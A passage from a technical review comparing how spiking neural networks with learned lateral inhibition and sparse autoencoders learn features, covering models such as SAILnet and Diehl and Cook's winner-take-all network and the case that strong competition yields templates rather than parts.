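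None of this shows that inhibition determines which features a network learns. The three iterative VAEs use the same overlap-based inhibition, yet they learned very different atoms on natural images. The Poisson model learned small oriented edges like those that cells in the primary visual cortex prefer. The Gaussian model with a ReLU learned spots of a few pixels, and the plain Gaussian model learned patterns with no obvious structure. The one-pass Poisson VAE, which has no inhibition, learned edges about as good as LCA's. In these experiments, the latent distribution affected the atoms more than the presence of inhibition. However, all of these models learn their atoms by following the gradient of an overall objective, while many spiking networks change each connection by a local rule that uses only the activity of the cells it joins.

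## Spiking networks that learn image features through inhibition

Several groups have studied spiking neurons that use purely local learning rules and also learn how strongly to inhibit one another. On small patches of photographs, these neurons learn at least roughly the same features as sparse coding. Inhibition seems to matter more for keeping the neurons from all learning the same edge detector than for producing a good one.

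### The edges to match

The benchmark comes from Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They whitened ten photographs of the American northwest to filter out most of the correlation between neighbouring pixels, then trained 192 atoms on 16 × 16-pixel patches from them. Their model has no spikes, but its equation for the latents contains the same overlap-weighted inhibition as LCA.

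After about 400,000 patches, most of the atoms had become short light and dark stripes, each with its own orientation and width and confined to a small part of the patch. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond best to similar patterns. The pattern of light and dark that drives a cell is its receptive field, and researchers usually describe it with a Gabor function, a wave that fades away from its centre. The learned fields matched those in V1 well but were less elongated. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while those of real simple cells are about twice as long as wide.

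Decorrelation alone does not produce this result. Principal component analysis also finds uncorrelated components, but it does not require them to be sparse. On natural images, its components spread across the whole patch, and most do not resemble receptive fields in V1.

Olshausen and Field also tested their algorithm on artificial images built from known parts, including overlapping Gabor patterns, and it recovered the parts. Photographs don't allow this check because nobody knows their true features. Most of the spiking models below learn from photographs and are judged by how much their results resemble V1. That is a sensible test for a model of the brain, but only indirect evidence that a network has found the right features.

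### Földiák's network

The local rules go back to a network that Peter Földiák published in 1990, which also did not use spikes. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) summarizes the network as a combination of Hebbian forward connections, anti-Hebbian lateral connections and a local control on each unit's threshold. A Hebbian connection strengthens when the units at its two ends are active together. Under the anti-Hebbian rule, two units inhibit each other more strongly the more often they are active together.

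Earlier models used inhibition of constant strength, which left only one unit active for each input. With learned inhibition, units that respond to unrelated things hardly suppress each other, so several can be active at once and together represent an image by its parts.

The usual test uses images made of horizontal and vertical bars. With eight positions in each direction, 16 units that each detect one bar can represent all 64 possible crosses, while a network that learned whole crosses would need 64 units. In *Asynchronous Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks*, Aguiar and Hennig (2025) repeated the test with a newer network similar to Földiák's, also with graded activity. The units learned single bars when they held each image for 500 time steps and changed the weights only at the end, but learned crosses when they changed the weights at every step.

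Both versions had lateral inhibition that learned by the same kind of rule, so the timing of learning made the difference. Early in a presentation, before inhibition has narrowed down which units respond, every active unit moves its weights towards the whole image. In a third version, Aguiar and Hennig recovered the bars without waiting for the network to settle. A unit changed its weights when its activity passed a threshold and then could not change them again for a while. Most units ended up with nearly the same weights as in the version that waited. Without the pause, the network went back to learning whole patterns. Aguiar and Hennig suggest that sparse spikes might limit learning in a similar way, but they did not test a spiking network.

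### SAILnet's three rules

Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, rebuilt Földiák's design with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and called it SAILnet (Sparse And Independent Local network). It has 1,536 neurons for 16 × 16-pixel patches of whitened photographs, or six neurons per pixel. Each patch supplies the neurons with a steady current for five membrane time constants, simulated in 50 steps. When a neuron spikes, it takes current away from each of the other neurons by an amount that depends on the inhibitory weight between the two. A neuron's output is the number of spikes it fires while the patch is presented.

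Write nᵢ for the spike count of neuron i, xₖ for the value of pixel k, Qᵢₖ for the feedforward weight between them, Wᵢⱼ for the inhibitory weight between neurons i and j, and θᵢ for the firing threshold. The learning rules are then:

ΔQᵢₖ = β nᵢ(xₖ − nᵢQᵢₖ)

ΔWᵢⱼ = α(nᵢnⱼ − p²)

Δθᵢ = γ(nᵢ − p)

Here α, β and γ are small learning rates, and p is the target number of spikes per neuron per patch. The whole network fires about 75 spikes per patch, so p is about 0.05, or one spike per neuron every twenty patches.

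The threshold rule is the simplest: it raises a neuron's threshold if the neuron fires more than p on average and lowers it if the neuron fires less. This gives each neuron lifetime sparseness and keeps it from falling silent permanently.

The inhibitory rule drives correlations towards zero. If two neurons fire independently at the target rate p = 0.05, the average product of their spike counts is p², or 0.0025. If they instead both fire once on 2 per cent of patches, the average product is 0.02. This is above p², so the inhibition between them grows until they fire together on about one patch in 400.

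The feedforward rule, which makes the weights represent the input, is Erkki Oja's form of Hebbian learning, with a second term that stops the weights from growing without limit. The weights settle when each one equals the average of nᵢxₖ divided by the average of nᵢ². A neuron's atom is therefore proportional to the average of the patches that make it fire, with each patch weighted by the number of spikes it evokes. Inhibition, rather than the feedforward rule, pushes the atom away from what other neurons have already learned. It does so indirectly, by changing which patches make the neuron fire.

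### Why local rules come close to sparse coding

Sparse coding changes the feedforward weights by a different rule:

ΔQᵢₖ = β nᵢ(xₖ − Σⱼ nⱼQⱼₖ)

The sum is the whole network's reconstruction of pixel k, so a connection that followed this rule would need to know the spikes and weights of every other neuron. SAILnet replaces the sum with nᵢQᵢₖ, the neuron's own contribution. Zylberberg and colleagues worked out what the replacement costs. If the weights change slowly, one can average over many patches, and the part that SAILnet leaves out is

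Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨nᵢnⱼ⟩Qⱼₖ

where the angle brackets stand for the average. When the neurons are uncorrelated and all fire at the target rate, each ⟨nᵢnⱼ⟩ equals p². The missing part is then p² times the sum of the other neurons' weights to that pixel. Zylberberg and colleagues argue that this is small because p is small and because the weights have both signs, so that they tend to cancel.

The cancellation matters more than their wording suggests. With p² at 0.0025 and 1,535 other neurons, the missing part would be about 3.8 if all the weights were 1, while the neuron's own term could be as small as 0.05. Low activity alone would therefore not make the approximation good. But we can expect cancellation because the missing part is roughly p times the network's average reconstruction of the pixel, and the preprocessing gives the pixels an average of zero. The missing part should therefore be small in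 a network that reconstructs its input well.

In the derivation, inhibition also keeps the network in the range where the local rule is a fair substitute, by reducing correlations between neurons. Without inhibition, neurons with overlapping atoms would fire together, and ⟨nᵢnⱼ⟩ would exceed p² in exactly the cases where the other neuron's weights matter most. The local rule is still an approximation that holds on average over patches, and it doesn't guarantee that SAILnet finds the same dictionary as sparse coding.

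Olshausen and Field had also described their own rule as local, and the disagreement is about how the circuit is wired. If an extra layer holds the residual, as in the circuit Parpart and colleagues used, each connection could receive the error for its pixel directly. SAILnet has no such layer, and its designers doubt that a cortical synapse could get the information without one.

### What SAILnet learned

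Multiplying each neuron's spike count by its atom and adding the results gives an approximate copy of the patch. Some loss is unavoidable because 75 spikes replace 256 graded numbers. Zylberberg and colleagues decoded a photograph that the network had not seen in training, and the result was recognizable but visibly different from the original.

To compare SAILnet with V1, they fitted Gabor functions to its receptive fields and to fields that Dario Ringach had recorded from macaque monkeys. Both sets included small round spots, patterns of several parallel stripes, and long edges. The widths and lengths of the model's fields covered the whole range of the monkeys' fields. Only one earlier sparse coding model, by Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer, had matched the recordings quantitatively, and it used graded units and a non-local rule.

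However, the comparison leaves out most of the data. Only 299 of the model's fields and 116 of the 250 recorded ones passed the quality checks, which excluded poor fits and fields too close to the edge of the patch. Zylberberg and colleagues also accepted noisier fits for the monkey data than for the model. The result shows that SAILnet can produce all the shapes found in those 116 cells, but not that it produces them in the right proportions.

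Across 30,000 images, the correlations between pairs of SAILnet neurons clustered tightly around zero. Recordings from visual cortex also give values near zero, though with more spread. The lack of strong negative correlations in SAILnet is less impressive, because the low firing rate limits how negative they can be. If each neuron fired at most once per patch, two neurons that never fired together would have a correlation of only −0.05. The main effect of the inhibition is the near absence of positive correlations, which does not by itself show that the neurons are independent.

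SAILnet also learned a pattern of inhibition close to the one that LCA prescribes. Neurons whose fields overlap strongly tend to inhibit each other strongly, even though the learning rule uses only spike counts. The match is a trend across pairs rather than an equality, but it is some of the best evidence that a spiking network could learn the wiring for explaining away instead of having it built in. Unlike in LCA, neurons with opposed atoms don't excite each other, because SAILnet sets negative inhibitory weights to zero. The features looked much the same when Zylberberg and colleagues lifted this restriction.

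SAILnet is less realistic in other ways. Pixels reach it as graded currents, and the same neurons both excite later stages and directly inhibit one another, which real cortical neurons do not do. *Representation Learning using Event-based STDP* (2017) points out that SAILnet's learning rules are local in space but not in time. They need the total spike count for an image's whole presentation, so a connection would have to store the count and detect when the image changed. Zylberberg and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that eye movements might signal the change.

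### Separate inhibitory neurons

Under Dale's law, a neuron either excites its targets or inhibits them, but not both. Excitatory cells in the cortex therefore suppress one another through inhibitory cells. *Inhibitory interneurons enable sparse code formation in a spiking circuit model* (King, Zylberberg and DeWeese, 2012) added a population of inhibitory cells to SAILnet, and a new learning rule that lets them jointly find and suppress correlations among the excitatory cells. The full version followed in 2013, and ModelDB, a public archive of neural models, lists its code.

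King and colleagues tested whether a few inhibitory cells can replace a separate connection for every pair of excitatory cells. They used 8 × 8 patches, with between 64 and 384 excitatory cells and between 3 and 64 inhibitory ones. Adding inhibitory cells made the excitatory fields more distinct and lowered the reconstruction error. In networks with at least four neurons per pixel, adding more made little difference once inhibitory cells made up about a fifth of all neurons, which is about the same proportion as in the visual cortex. The excitatory cells still learned Gabor-like fields, so the direct inhibition in SAILnet appears to have been a harmless simplification.

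Ruslim, Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, built a much more biologically realistic network, with 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons. It includes connections from the input to the inhibitory cells and among the excitatory cells, both of which King and colleagues had left out. The input arrives as random spikes from 512 simulated cells, half of which respond to light spots and half to dark ones. All connections learn by spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), in which the timing of individual spikes determines how a connection changes, so learning doesn't require a spike count over the whole presentation.

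An inhibitory neuron in the model strengthens its connections to and from excitatory neurons that fire at about the same time as it does. Excitatory neurons with similar receptive fields therefore come to share inhibitory neurons and suppress one another through them. Inhibition is stronger between neurons with more similar fields, as in SAILnet and LCA, although no rule in this model uses a target correlation.

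Of the 400 excitatory neurons, 369 learned receptive fields that a Gabor function fits with an error below 10 per cent. Their shapes span much the same range as those of cells recorded in cats and monkeys, though some recorded shapes are missing. The receptive fields, which are the network's atoms, were uncorrelated on average, but the neurons' firing still had a slightly positive average correlation. Ruslim and colleagues attribute this to the input cells, whose firing is also positively correlated.

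Ruslim and colleagues correctly emphasize that sparse activity emerged without an objective that required it, but the sparseness comes partly from a setting that the designers chose, as it does in SAILnet. Each excitatory neuron adjusts its threshold to reach a target of two spikes per second. When the researchers raised this target in steps to 20, both population and lifetime sparseness fell and the receptive fields became more alike.

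Other work derives the wiring mathematically. *Efficient coding in biophysically realistic excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks* obtains the connections between excitatory and inhibitory neurons from an objective that balances accuracy against energy use. Such models can show what a well-wired spiking network can represent, but not whether its neurons could learn that wiring from images.

### Removing the inhibition

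In *Sensory coding and contrast invariance emerge from the control of plastic inhibition*, Larisch, Gönner and colleagues (2021) built a spiking model of V1 with 144 excitatory and 36 inhibitory neurons to find out what inhibition contributes to learning. They trained it on 12 × 12 patches, then repeated the training with the inhibition altered or removed, running each version 20 times. When they froze some of the connections, they set them to shuffled weights from a trained network, which removed the pattern of inhibition but kept its total amount about the same.

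| Inhibition during learning | Variety of preferred orientations |
|---|---|
| All connections learn | Highest |
| Connections from excitatory to inhibitory neurons frozen | Somewhat lower |
| Connections from inhibitory to excitatory neurons frozen | Much lower |
| No inhibition | Lowest |

Without inhibition, the neurons still learned oriented fields, but most of these had similar orientations and positions. Weaker inhibition gave about the same variety as stronger inhibition, as long as it could learn. Variety therefore depends mostly on having inhibition that can adapt to the neurons it connects.

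Larisch and colleagues also trained a network normally and then blocked its inhibition. The receptive fields stayed as varied as before because learning had finished, but the average correlation between neurons rose from 0.32 to 0.60. Inhibition thus affects the features while they form and separately affects the neurons' activity at every moment. A network could in principle keep the first effect without the second, so an SAE could learn a good dictionary through competitive training and still run with a one-pass encoder.

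In the same experiment, blocking inhibition changed the correlations most for neurons with dissimilar fields, even though the strongest inhibition runs between neurons with similar fields. Without inhibition, correlations rose from near zero to about 0.4 for dissimilar pairs, but only from about 0.8 to 0.95 for very similar pairs. Larisch and colleagues explain that high-contrast patches excite nearly all neurons together, and inhibition removes this shared response. Neurons with nearly identical fields remain correlated because they respond to the same thing. Much of the decorrelation in this network therefore corrects for contrast, and less of it comes from competition between neurons that could represent the same edge.

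Fixed inhibition does even worse in the model from *Sparse coding with a somato-dendritic rule* (Drix, Hafner and Schmuker, 2020). Each neuron has a dendrite, which adds up the input and has graded activity, and a cell body, which receives the inhibition and fires spikes. The neuron strengthens its weights to an input when the cell body fires strongly, and weakens them when the dendrite is active but inhibition keeps the cell body quiet. Inhibition therefore directly determines what each neuron learns, and this version of the model has no adjustable threshold to keep the firing rate in range. If the inhibitory weights can't change, all the neurons learn the same unselective field.

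However, fixed inhibition does not always prevent learning. *A spiking neural network for active efficient coding* describes a 2025 model with simple and complex cells, in which neurons that receive input from the same part of the image inhibit each other with constant strength. When one neuron spikes, it lowers the voltage of all the others by a set amount, which helps them learn different fields. Whether a network needs learned inhibition seems to depend on what else keeps its neurons stable, so the failure in Drix and colleagues' model should not count as a general rule.

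### Edges without inhibition

*Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation* (2016) gives a general explanation of why neurons learn oriented edges, as they did in the network without inhibition. When a connection changes in proportion to its input times a nonlinear function of the neuron's output, strong responses affect learning more than weak ones. The neuron gradually comes to respond to patterns that are usually absent but occasionally strong, such as edges in photographs. For a single unit, sparse coding is an example of this kind of learning.

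Such rules normally need whitened input. In raw photographs neighbouring pixels are so strongly correlated that a neuron learns broad patterns of brightness instead. de Brito and Gerstner (2024), in *Learning what matters*, found a rule that avoids the problem. For a neuron with input x, weights w and output y, it is

Δw = η(xy² − hxy)

where η is the learning rate and h is a running average of y². The first term strengthens connections that are active during strong responses. The second weakens connections in proportion to their ordinary correlation with the output. Because h tracks the neuron's own activity, the second term cancels exactly the part of the first that comes from pairwise correlations in the input. Only the rarer, higher-order structure is left to guide learning.

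De Brito and Gerstner first tried the rule on a neuron with three groups of 20 inputs. One group shared a sparse signal, another shared a Gaussian signal with 1.2 times the spread, and the last carried only background noise. The neuron learned the sparse signal. It learned the Gaussian signal when they used a version of Oja's rule instead, because that signal varied more. They then built a spiking version with a form of STDP, and its neurons learned localized, oriented receptive fields from natural images without whitening or lateral inhibition.

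This result shows that spiking neurons can find edges without inhibition. But the rule improves each neuron separately, with no term for what the others have learned, so two neurons that start with similar weights can end up with the same edge, much as they did in Larisch and colleagues' network without inhibition. Drix and colleagues describe networks like theirs as combining a search by each neuron for an unusual pattern in the data with competition that makes the neurons choose different patterns. On the evidence from images, the search can work alone, but the resulting dictionary may contain many copies of a few atoms.

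### Features other than edges

Many methods learn edge-like features, including sparse coding without spikes, one-pass Poisson VAEs without lateral inhibition, and single neurons with the right learning rule. Learning edges therefore shows that a spiking network works, but does little to distinguish inhibition from these alternatives.

In a rare comparison on other data, Drix and colleagues trained 256 neurons on the MNIST digits, and the neurons learned pen strokes and fragments rather than whole digits. On small pictures of clothing, the neurons learned outlines and parts, and one responded to short sleeves. Drix and colleagues note that the pen strokes resemble those Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had found earlier with sparse autoencoders, though the algorithms differ. They suggest that both methods may have found the independent components of the digits.

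That directly supports the idea that inhibition and SAEs can find the same features, but the comparison relies on visual resemblance. Drix and colleagues did not match the two sets of atoms one to one, and MNIST has no list of true strokes to score either method against. The bars test has known parts, but the units in Aguiar and Hennig's version don't spike. Their problem is also much easier than an SAE's, since a horizontal and a vertical bar share only one pixel.

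The most abstract features these networks learn are things like a short sleeve. None of the networks has been trained on a language model's activity, which would fit SAILnet's assumptions especially poorly. SAILnet adjusts thresholds to push every neuron towards the same average firing rate, but some concepts occur in a large share of texts and others in very few. If a neuron started out detecting a rare concept, its threshold would keep falling until the neuron also responded to something else.

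## The case that strong competition gives templates instead of parts

In SAILnet, dozens of neurons can fire for one image patch. Many other spiking networks use much stronger inhibition, so only one neuron or a few nearly identical ones respond to each input. Sceptics expect such strong competition to produce templates of whole inputs instead of parts that can be combined.

### Learning from the timing of spikes

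Most of these networks learn by spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). If an input fires just before the neuron, it may have helped to cause the spike, so the connection gets stronger. Otherwise the connection gets weaker. Vaila, Chiasson and Saxena (2019), in *Deep Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks for Image Classification*, use a simple version of the rule for a weight w between 0 and 1:

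Δw = a⁺w(1 − w) if the input fires first or at the same time

Δw = −a⁻w(1 − w) otherwise

The learning rates a⁺ and a⁻ start at 0.004 and 0.003. With these values, a weight rises on average if its input precedes more than about 43 per cent of the neuron's spikes, and falls if it precedes fewer. The weights therefore move towards 1 or 0 over time, and the neuron keeps strong connections from all the inputs that usually precede its spikes.

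Vaila and colleagues tested the rule on 100 inputs that fired at random except for a fixed five-millisecond pattern that kept recurring. After about three seconds of simulated time, the output neuron fired only when the pattern appeared. It had learned the whole pattern, and nothing in the rule would have divided it into parts. The rule also doesn't prevent all the neurons in a layer from learning the same pattern, so these networks add inhibition.

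### A winner-take-all network for digits

In *Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, Diehl and Cook (2015) trained a network of this kind on the MNIST digits. Each of the 784 pixels drives an input neuron, which fires randomly at up to 64 spikes per second for 350 milliseconds. Every input neuron connects to every excitatory neuron. Each excitatory neuron drives its own inhibitory neuron, which suppresses all the other excitatory neurons equally.

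When an excitatory neuron fires, each of its input weights changes by

Δw = η(x − x_tar)(w_max − w)^μ

Here x is a trace of the input's recent activity, which rises by 1 with each input spike and then decays. The weight grows if the trace is above the target x_tar and shrinks if it is below. The learning rate is η, and the last factor slows growth as the weight approaches its maximum.

Suppose a neuron happens to fire for an image of a 3. Its weights from the bright pixels grow and those from the dark pixels shrink, so it responds more strongly to similar 3s, and its weights gradually move towards their average. Its spikes also keep most other neurons silent, which stops them from learning the same images. Each neuron's threshold rises whenever it fires and then slowly decays, which prevents a few neurons from winning every time.

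Diehl and Cook arranged each neuron's weights as a picture, and the pictures looked like typical handwritten digits. They used the labels only after training, to assign each neuron to the digit that excited it most. The network then classified a new image as the digit whose neurons fired most on average.

| Excitatory neurons | Training images shown, with repeats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40,000 | 82.9% |
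| 400 | 180,000 | 87.0% |
| 1,600 | 420,000 | 91.9% |
| 6,400 | 900,000 | 95.0% |

Each fourfold increase in neurons cut errors by between a quarter and two fifths. Diehl and Cook compare their network to k-means, an algorithm that assigns each input to its nearest template and then moves each template to the average of its inputs. With enough neurons, they say, the network would act much like looking up the most similar training images, so they expected accuracy to level off at 95 to 97 per cent. Three other versions of STDP gave similar results, which suggests that the templates don't depend on one particular learning rule.

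Some of the errors are the kind we would expect from template matching. The network mistook about forty 7s for 9s, and Diehl and Cook note that many of these differed from a typical 9 only by a gap between the middle stroke and the top one. Such a small gap hardly changes the match with a whole 9, although a separate detector for closed loops might have registered it.

The inhibition in this network still lets several neurons fire for one image, so Diehl and Cook call it a "soft" form of winner-take-all. The largest version fired about 17 spikes per digit, and when it answered correctly, about 16 of them came from neurons assigned to the right digit. A code with several active neurons is therefore not necessarily made of parts, since the neurons may all be templates for the same digit.

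### One cause or several

The mathematical explanation comes from Nessler, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Computation Emerges in Generic Cortical Microcircuits through Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*. In their network, a neuron's firing rate grows exponentially with its voltage, and all neurons receive the same inhibition I. If uₖ is the excitatory drive to neuron k, the probability that the next spike comes from that neuron is

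exp(uₖ − I) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ − I) = exp(uₖ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The inhibition cancels, so it affects when the next spike occurs but not which neuron is likely to fire it. In LCA, by contrast, the inhibition between two units depends on their overlap, so an active recipe unit suppresses the law unit more than the French unit.

Nessler and colleagues then show that their version of STDP drives each weight towards the logarithm of the probability that its input was active just before the neuron fired. A similar rule makes each neuron's excitability reflect how often it fires. The drive uₖ then combines how common a cause is with how well it predicts the input, and each spike is a random guess at the cause. Together, the guesses and the weight changes approximate expectation maximization, a standard method for fitting models with hidden causes. Nessler and colleagues prove that learning converges to a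 local optimum for simplified neurons.

The model being fitted is a mixture:

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ p(x | k)

Here πₖ is the share of inputs due to cause k. An SAE instead rebuilds the input as

x ≈ Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ

The mixture adds up the probabilities of rival explanations, only one of which produced the input, whereas the SAE adds up contributions that can all be present at once. A mixture unit for French texts therefore competes with one for legal texts even if the two features are unrelated. Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that explaining away needs a more complex architecture, perhaps one built from several such circuits.

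Suppose ordinary English, ordinary French, English legal and French legal texts are equally common. The French and law atoms used earlier have activities (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) on these texts, in that order. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct all four kinds exactly. With two templates, one of the best k-means solutions is (0.5, 0) for the non-legal texts and (0.5, 1) for the legal ones, which doesn't distinguish French from English. K-means needs four templates to represent all four kinds exactly.

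The difference grows quickly with more features. Ten parts that occur independently make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, including the one with no parts. A template layer may need a unit for each combination, while a layer of part detectors needs ten. The smallest Gemma dictionary mentioned earlier has 16,384 latents, which could form about 134 million pairs alone.

However, 1,024 is an upper limit. If no more than three of the ten parts occur together, there are only 176 combinations, and one template can cover several similar ones. The strokes of handwritten digits are far from independent, which helps explain why a hundred templates could classify 83 per cent of the digits correctly. The counting argument is strongest for inputs like text, where language, subject, tone and format can vary largely independently.

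### Spiking features against autoencoders

*Unsupervised Visual Feature Learning with Spike-timing-dependent Plasticity* (Falez, Tirilly and colleagues, 2019) compared spiking networks with sparse autoencoders by training both on 5 × 5-pixel patches of colour photographs. In the spiking networks, brighter inputs fired earlier, and only one neuron could fire at each position in the image. A linear classifier used the learned features to identify the photographs' subjects. The photographs came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and STL-10, which contains larger images in 10 classes.

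| Dataset | Spiking, 64 features | Autoencoder, 64 features | Spiking, 1,024 features | Autoencoder, 1,024 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.27% | 57.56% | 56.93% | 66.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.20% | 37.71% | 30.45% | 36.43% |
| STL-10 | 49.20% | 52.28% | 54.34% | 55.74% |

The autoencoders did better in every comparison. Falez and colleagues blame the winner-take-all inhibition, which they say makes the features too sparse and doesn't keep them different from one another. They call for softer inhibition that lets several neurons fire together.

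Falez and colleagues' evidence on sparseness is mixed. On a scale where 1 means that a single feature is active, the spiking network with 64 features scored 0.869 on CIFAR-10 and the autoencoder 0.352. When they switched off inhibition during feature extraction, the spiking network's sparseness fell to 0.638, but its accuracy also fell slightly, from 48.27 to 47.35 per cent. If excessive sparseness had been the main problem, accuracy should have risen. They had kept inhibition on during training because the network can't converge without it, so the test changed the activity but not the features. Autoencoders tuned to be about as sparse as the spiking network reached only 35 to 41 per cent accuracy, which suggests that extreme sparseness can be harmful, at least in an autoencoder.

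The evidence that inhibition failed to keep the features different is stronger. The average overlap between two features was 0.252 in the spiking network and 0.154 in the autoencoder. Some pairs of spiking features were almost identical, with an overlap of 0.999, and these were meaningful features rather than dead units. This probably happened because winner-take-all stops two neurons from responding to the same patch but still lets them respond to similar patches at different times. If each wins half the time, both can learn the same edge.

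Preprocessing also explains part of the gap. The spiking network received images that had passed through an edge filter, which discards much of the colour and brightness. With the same type of filter, the autoencoder's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 52.65 per cent, about halfway to the spiking network's. On greyscale images, though, the filter lowered the autoencoder's accuracy by only about one percentage point, leaving it seven points ahead of the spiking network.

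Falez and colleagues' results also don't show that competition produces templates of whole objects. The spiking features were mostly clean edges, because a 5 × 5 patch is too small to show much else. The autoencoder's features were more complex and harder to describe. So the study is better evidence that strong competition gives redundant features than that it gives templates instead of parts.

Both methods in the comparison are also old. The autoencoders used smooth sigmoid units and a penalty on average activity, unlike the SAEs that researchers now train on language models. Later work doesn't settle the matter. *Neuronal Competition Groups with Supervised STDP for Spike-Based Classification* (2024) uses two feature extractors, one spiking and one not, that it describes as the best in their categories. Both learn by local Hebbian rules, so neither is an autoencoder, and on CIFAR the non-spiking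 one supplies almost four times as many features.

A result from a non-spiking method suggests that templates learned through hard competition can still be useful features for classification. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) lists an accuracy of 62.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 for 64 k-means templates, and 79.6 per cent for 4,000. The first figure is higher than either method's score with 64 features in Falez and colleagues' study, and the second is higher than all their CIFAR-10 scores, although the set-ups were not matched. The k-means method chooses one winner during learning, but afterwards every template that is closer than average to the patch responds.

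### Letting several neurons win

Defenders of inhibition reply that winner-take-all competition is the problem, and that weaker competition can recover parts. The best spiking test of this is *Feedback inhibition shapes emergent computational properties of cortical microcircuit motifs* (Jonke, Legenstein and colleagues, 2017), which uses a network of 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons based on recordings from mouse cortex. An excitatory spike sets off each inhibitory neuron it reaches only 17 per cent of the time, so strong inhibition requires several excitatory neurons to fire.

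Jonke and colleagues used a hard version of the bars test. Up to three of 16 bars could be present at once, and they appeared and disappeared at different times. That allows 696 combinations, which is more than the number of excitatory neurons in the network. After 400 seconds of learning, a group of about 19 neurons had formed for each bar. After 1,000 seconds, the groups had an average F1 score of 0.87, where 1 means that a group fires exactly when its bar is present. When a 400-neuron winner-take-all network based on Nessler and colleagues' design learned from the same input for twice as long, its neurons specialized in combinations of bars instead.

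Critics of winner-take-all would predict exactly this, and its defenders claim the same for softer inhibition. But the two networks differed in other ways besides the strength of inhibition, including their learning rules.

*A probabilistic model for learning in cortical microcircuit motifs* (Legenstein, Jonke and colleagues, 2017) explains the result with a model that allows several causes at once. An input pixel is likely to be on if at least one active cause includes it. This is close to a noisy-OR and slightly different from the model behind an SAE. Where two bars cross, an SAE would add their contributions and predict a pixel twice as bright, while a noisy-OR would predict one about as bright as usual.

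In Legenstein and colleagues' model, inhibition represents an expectation about how many causes are active. They describe this number with a bell curve, centred on four in their illustration, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Under that curve, each active neuron lowers the odds of any other being active by about 15 per cent. These reductions accumulate, which limits the total number of active neurons but still allows several to be active together.

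Equal inhibition of this kind works for bars but may be too crude when some atoms overlap much more than others. In the earlier LCA example with λ at 0.2, an active recipe latent could silence the law latent only if the inhibitory weight were at least 0.75. If every pair had that weight, the French and law latents would also inhibit each other, even though their atoms don't overlap. With no recipe latent involved, their values on a French legal text would each fall from 0.8 to about 0.46.

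In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) test the effect of the number of winners more cleanly, though without spikes. Their autoencoder keeps the k largest latents, as TopK SAEs do. On MNIST, k = 100 gave very local features, k = 40 gave longer strokes, and k = 10 gave features that they considered too global. They also noticed that with a small k, such as 15, the network began by assigning latents to groups of images, much as k-means does, and the remaining latents then hardly learned. They solved this by starting with k = 100 and gradually lowering it.

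These results support the sceptics' main point, because reducing the number of winners moved the features from parts towards wholes. They also show that smaller parts aren't always better. The features at k = 100 were too primitive for a simple classifier, and Makhzani and Frey found the longer strokes more suitable.

### Competition within small areas

Another way to keep parts is to limit how far inhibition reaches. In *EMNIST Classification with Spiking Neural Network using SpykeFlow*, Vaila, Chiasson and Saxena (2020) trained a convolutional spiking network with 30 filters of 5 × 5 pixels. During learning, only one neuron could win in any 11 × 11 area, but neurons farther apart could win together. For one image of a handwritten 5, five different filters won, each in a different place.

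Such a network represents a character by its parts mainly because its designers made the filters too small to cover a whole character. The same hard competition would give templates in Diehl and Cook's network, where every neuron receives input from the entire image. Later layers can still form larger features by combining the outputs of earlier ones. Masquelier and Thorpe (2007), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features through Spike Timing Dependent Plasticity*, trained a layered spiking network on natural images and obtained features more complex than edges but simpler than whole objects.

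Local inhibition also has a probabilistic interpretation. *Distributed Bayesian Computation and Self-Organized Learning in Sheets of Spiking Neurons* (Bill, Buesing and colleagues, 2015) analyses sheets of neurons in which nearby cells compete and excitatory connections reach more widely across the sheet. It shows that the spikes can serve as samples from an approximate distribution over hidden causes. The sheet as a whole is no longer limited to one explanation for the entire input.

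Convolution reduces redundancy even when the competition stays hard. Ordinary k-means treats the same edge in two positions as two different patches, so it may learn several shifted copies of one template. According to *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, sharing filters across positions gave considerable gains over k-means on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 256 filters. *Convolutional Clustering for Unsupervised Learning* (2015) also reports that a convolutional form of k-means beat the ordinary one on STL-10 at every dictionary size tested, though neither method uses spikes.

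This remedy is hard to transfer to language models because their activity has no image-like spatial layout, so there is no obvious small area in which to confine the competition. Allowing more winners, or matching inhibition to overlap, seems more promising for these models.

### When a template is easier to read

Templates can be easy for people to interpret. Nessler and colleagues trained a hundred neurons on MNIST without labels, and a person could name the digit each had learned by looking at its weights. A single pen stroke is harder to name, because the same stroke may occur in a 4, a 7 and a 9. *C-SOM SNN*, a later paper on spiking networks, credits the inhibition in Diehl and Cook's network with "sparse, orthogonal coding", since each digit evokes a distinct pattern of activity. The responses fit that description, but the templates can still share many pixels, as those for 7 and 9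 do.

Templates work best when each input belongs to one familiar category and people care about that category. Even then, one template covers only part of the category. If the 6,400 neurons in Diehl and Cook's largest network were divided evenly among the digits, each digit would have 640 templates. A spike from one of the templates for 3 would be good evidence that the input is a 3, but its silence would be only weak evidence against a 3, because another template for 3 might have won.

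Parts are easier to interpret when the input combines several things that a person would name separately. A template for French legal texts has a clear label, but anyone looking for all French texts would also have to find every other template that includes French. Small parts can be clear too. Falez and colleagues found the spiking network's edge features easy to understand, even though the autoencoder's less tidy features classified the photographs better.

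## Where the two kinds of sparsity differ

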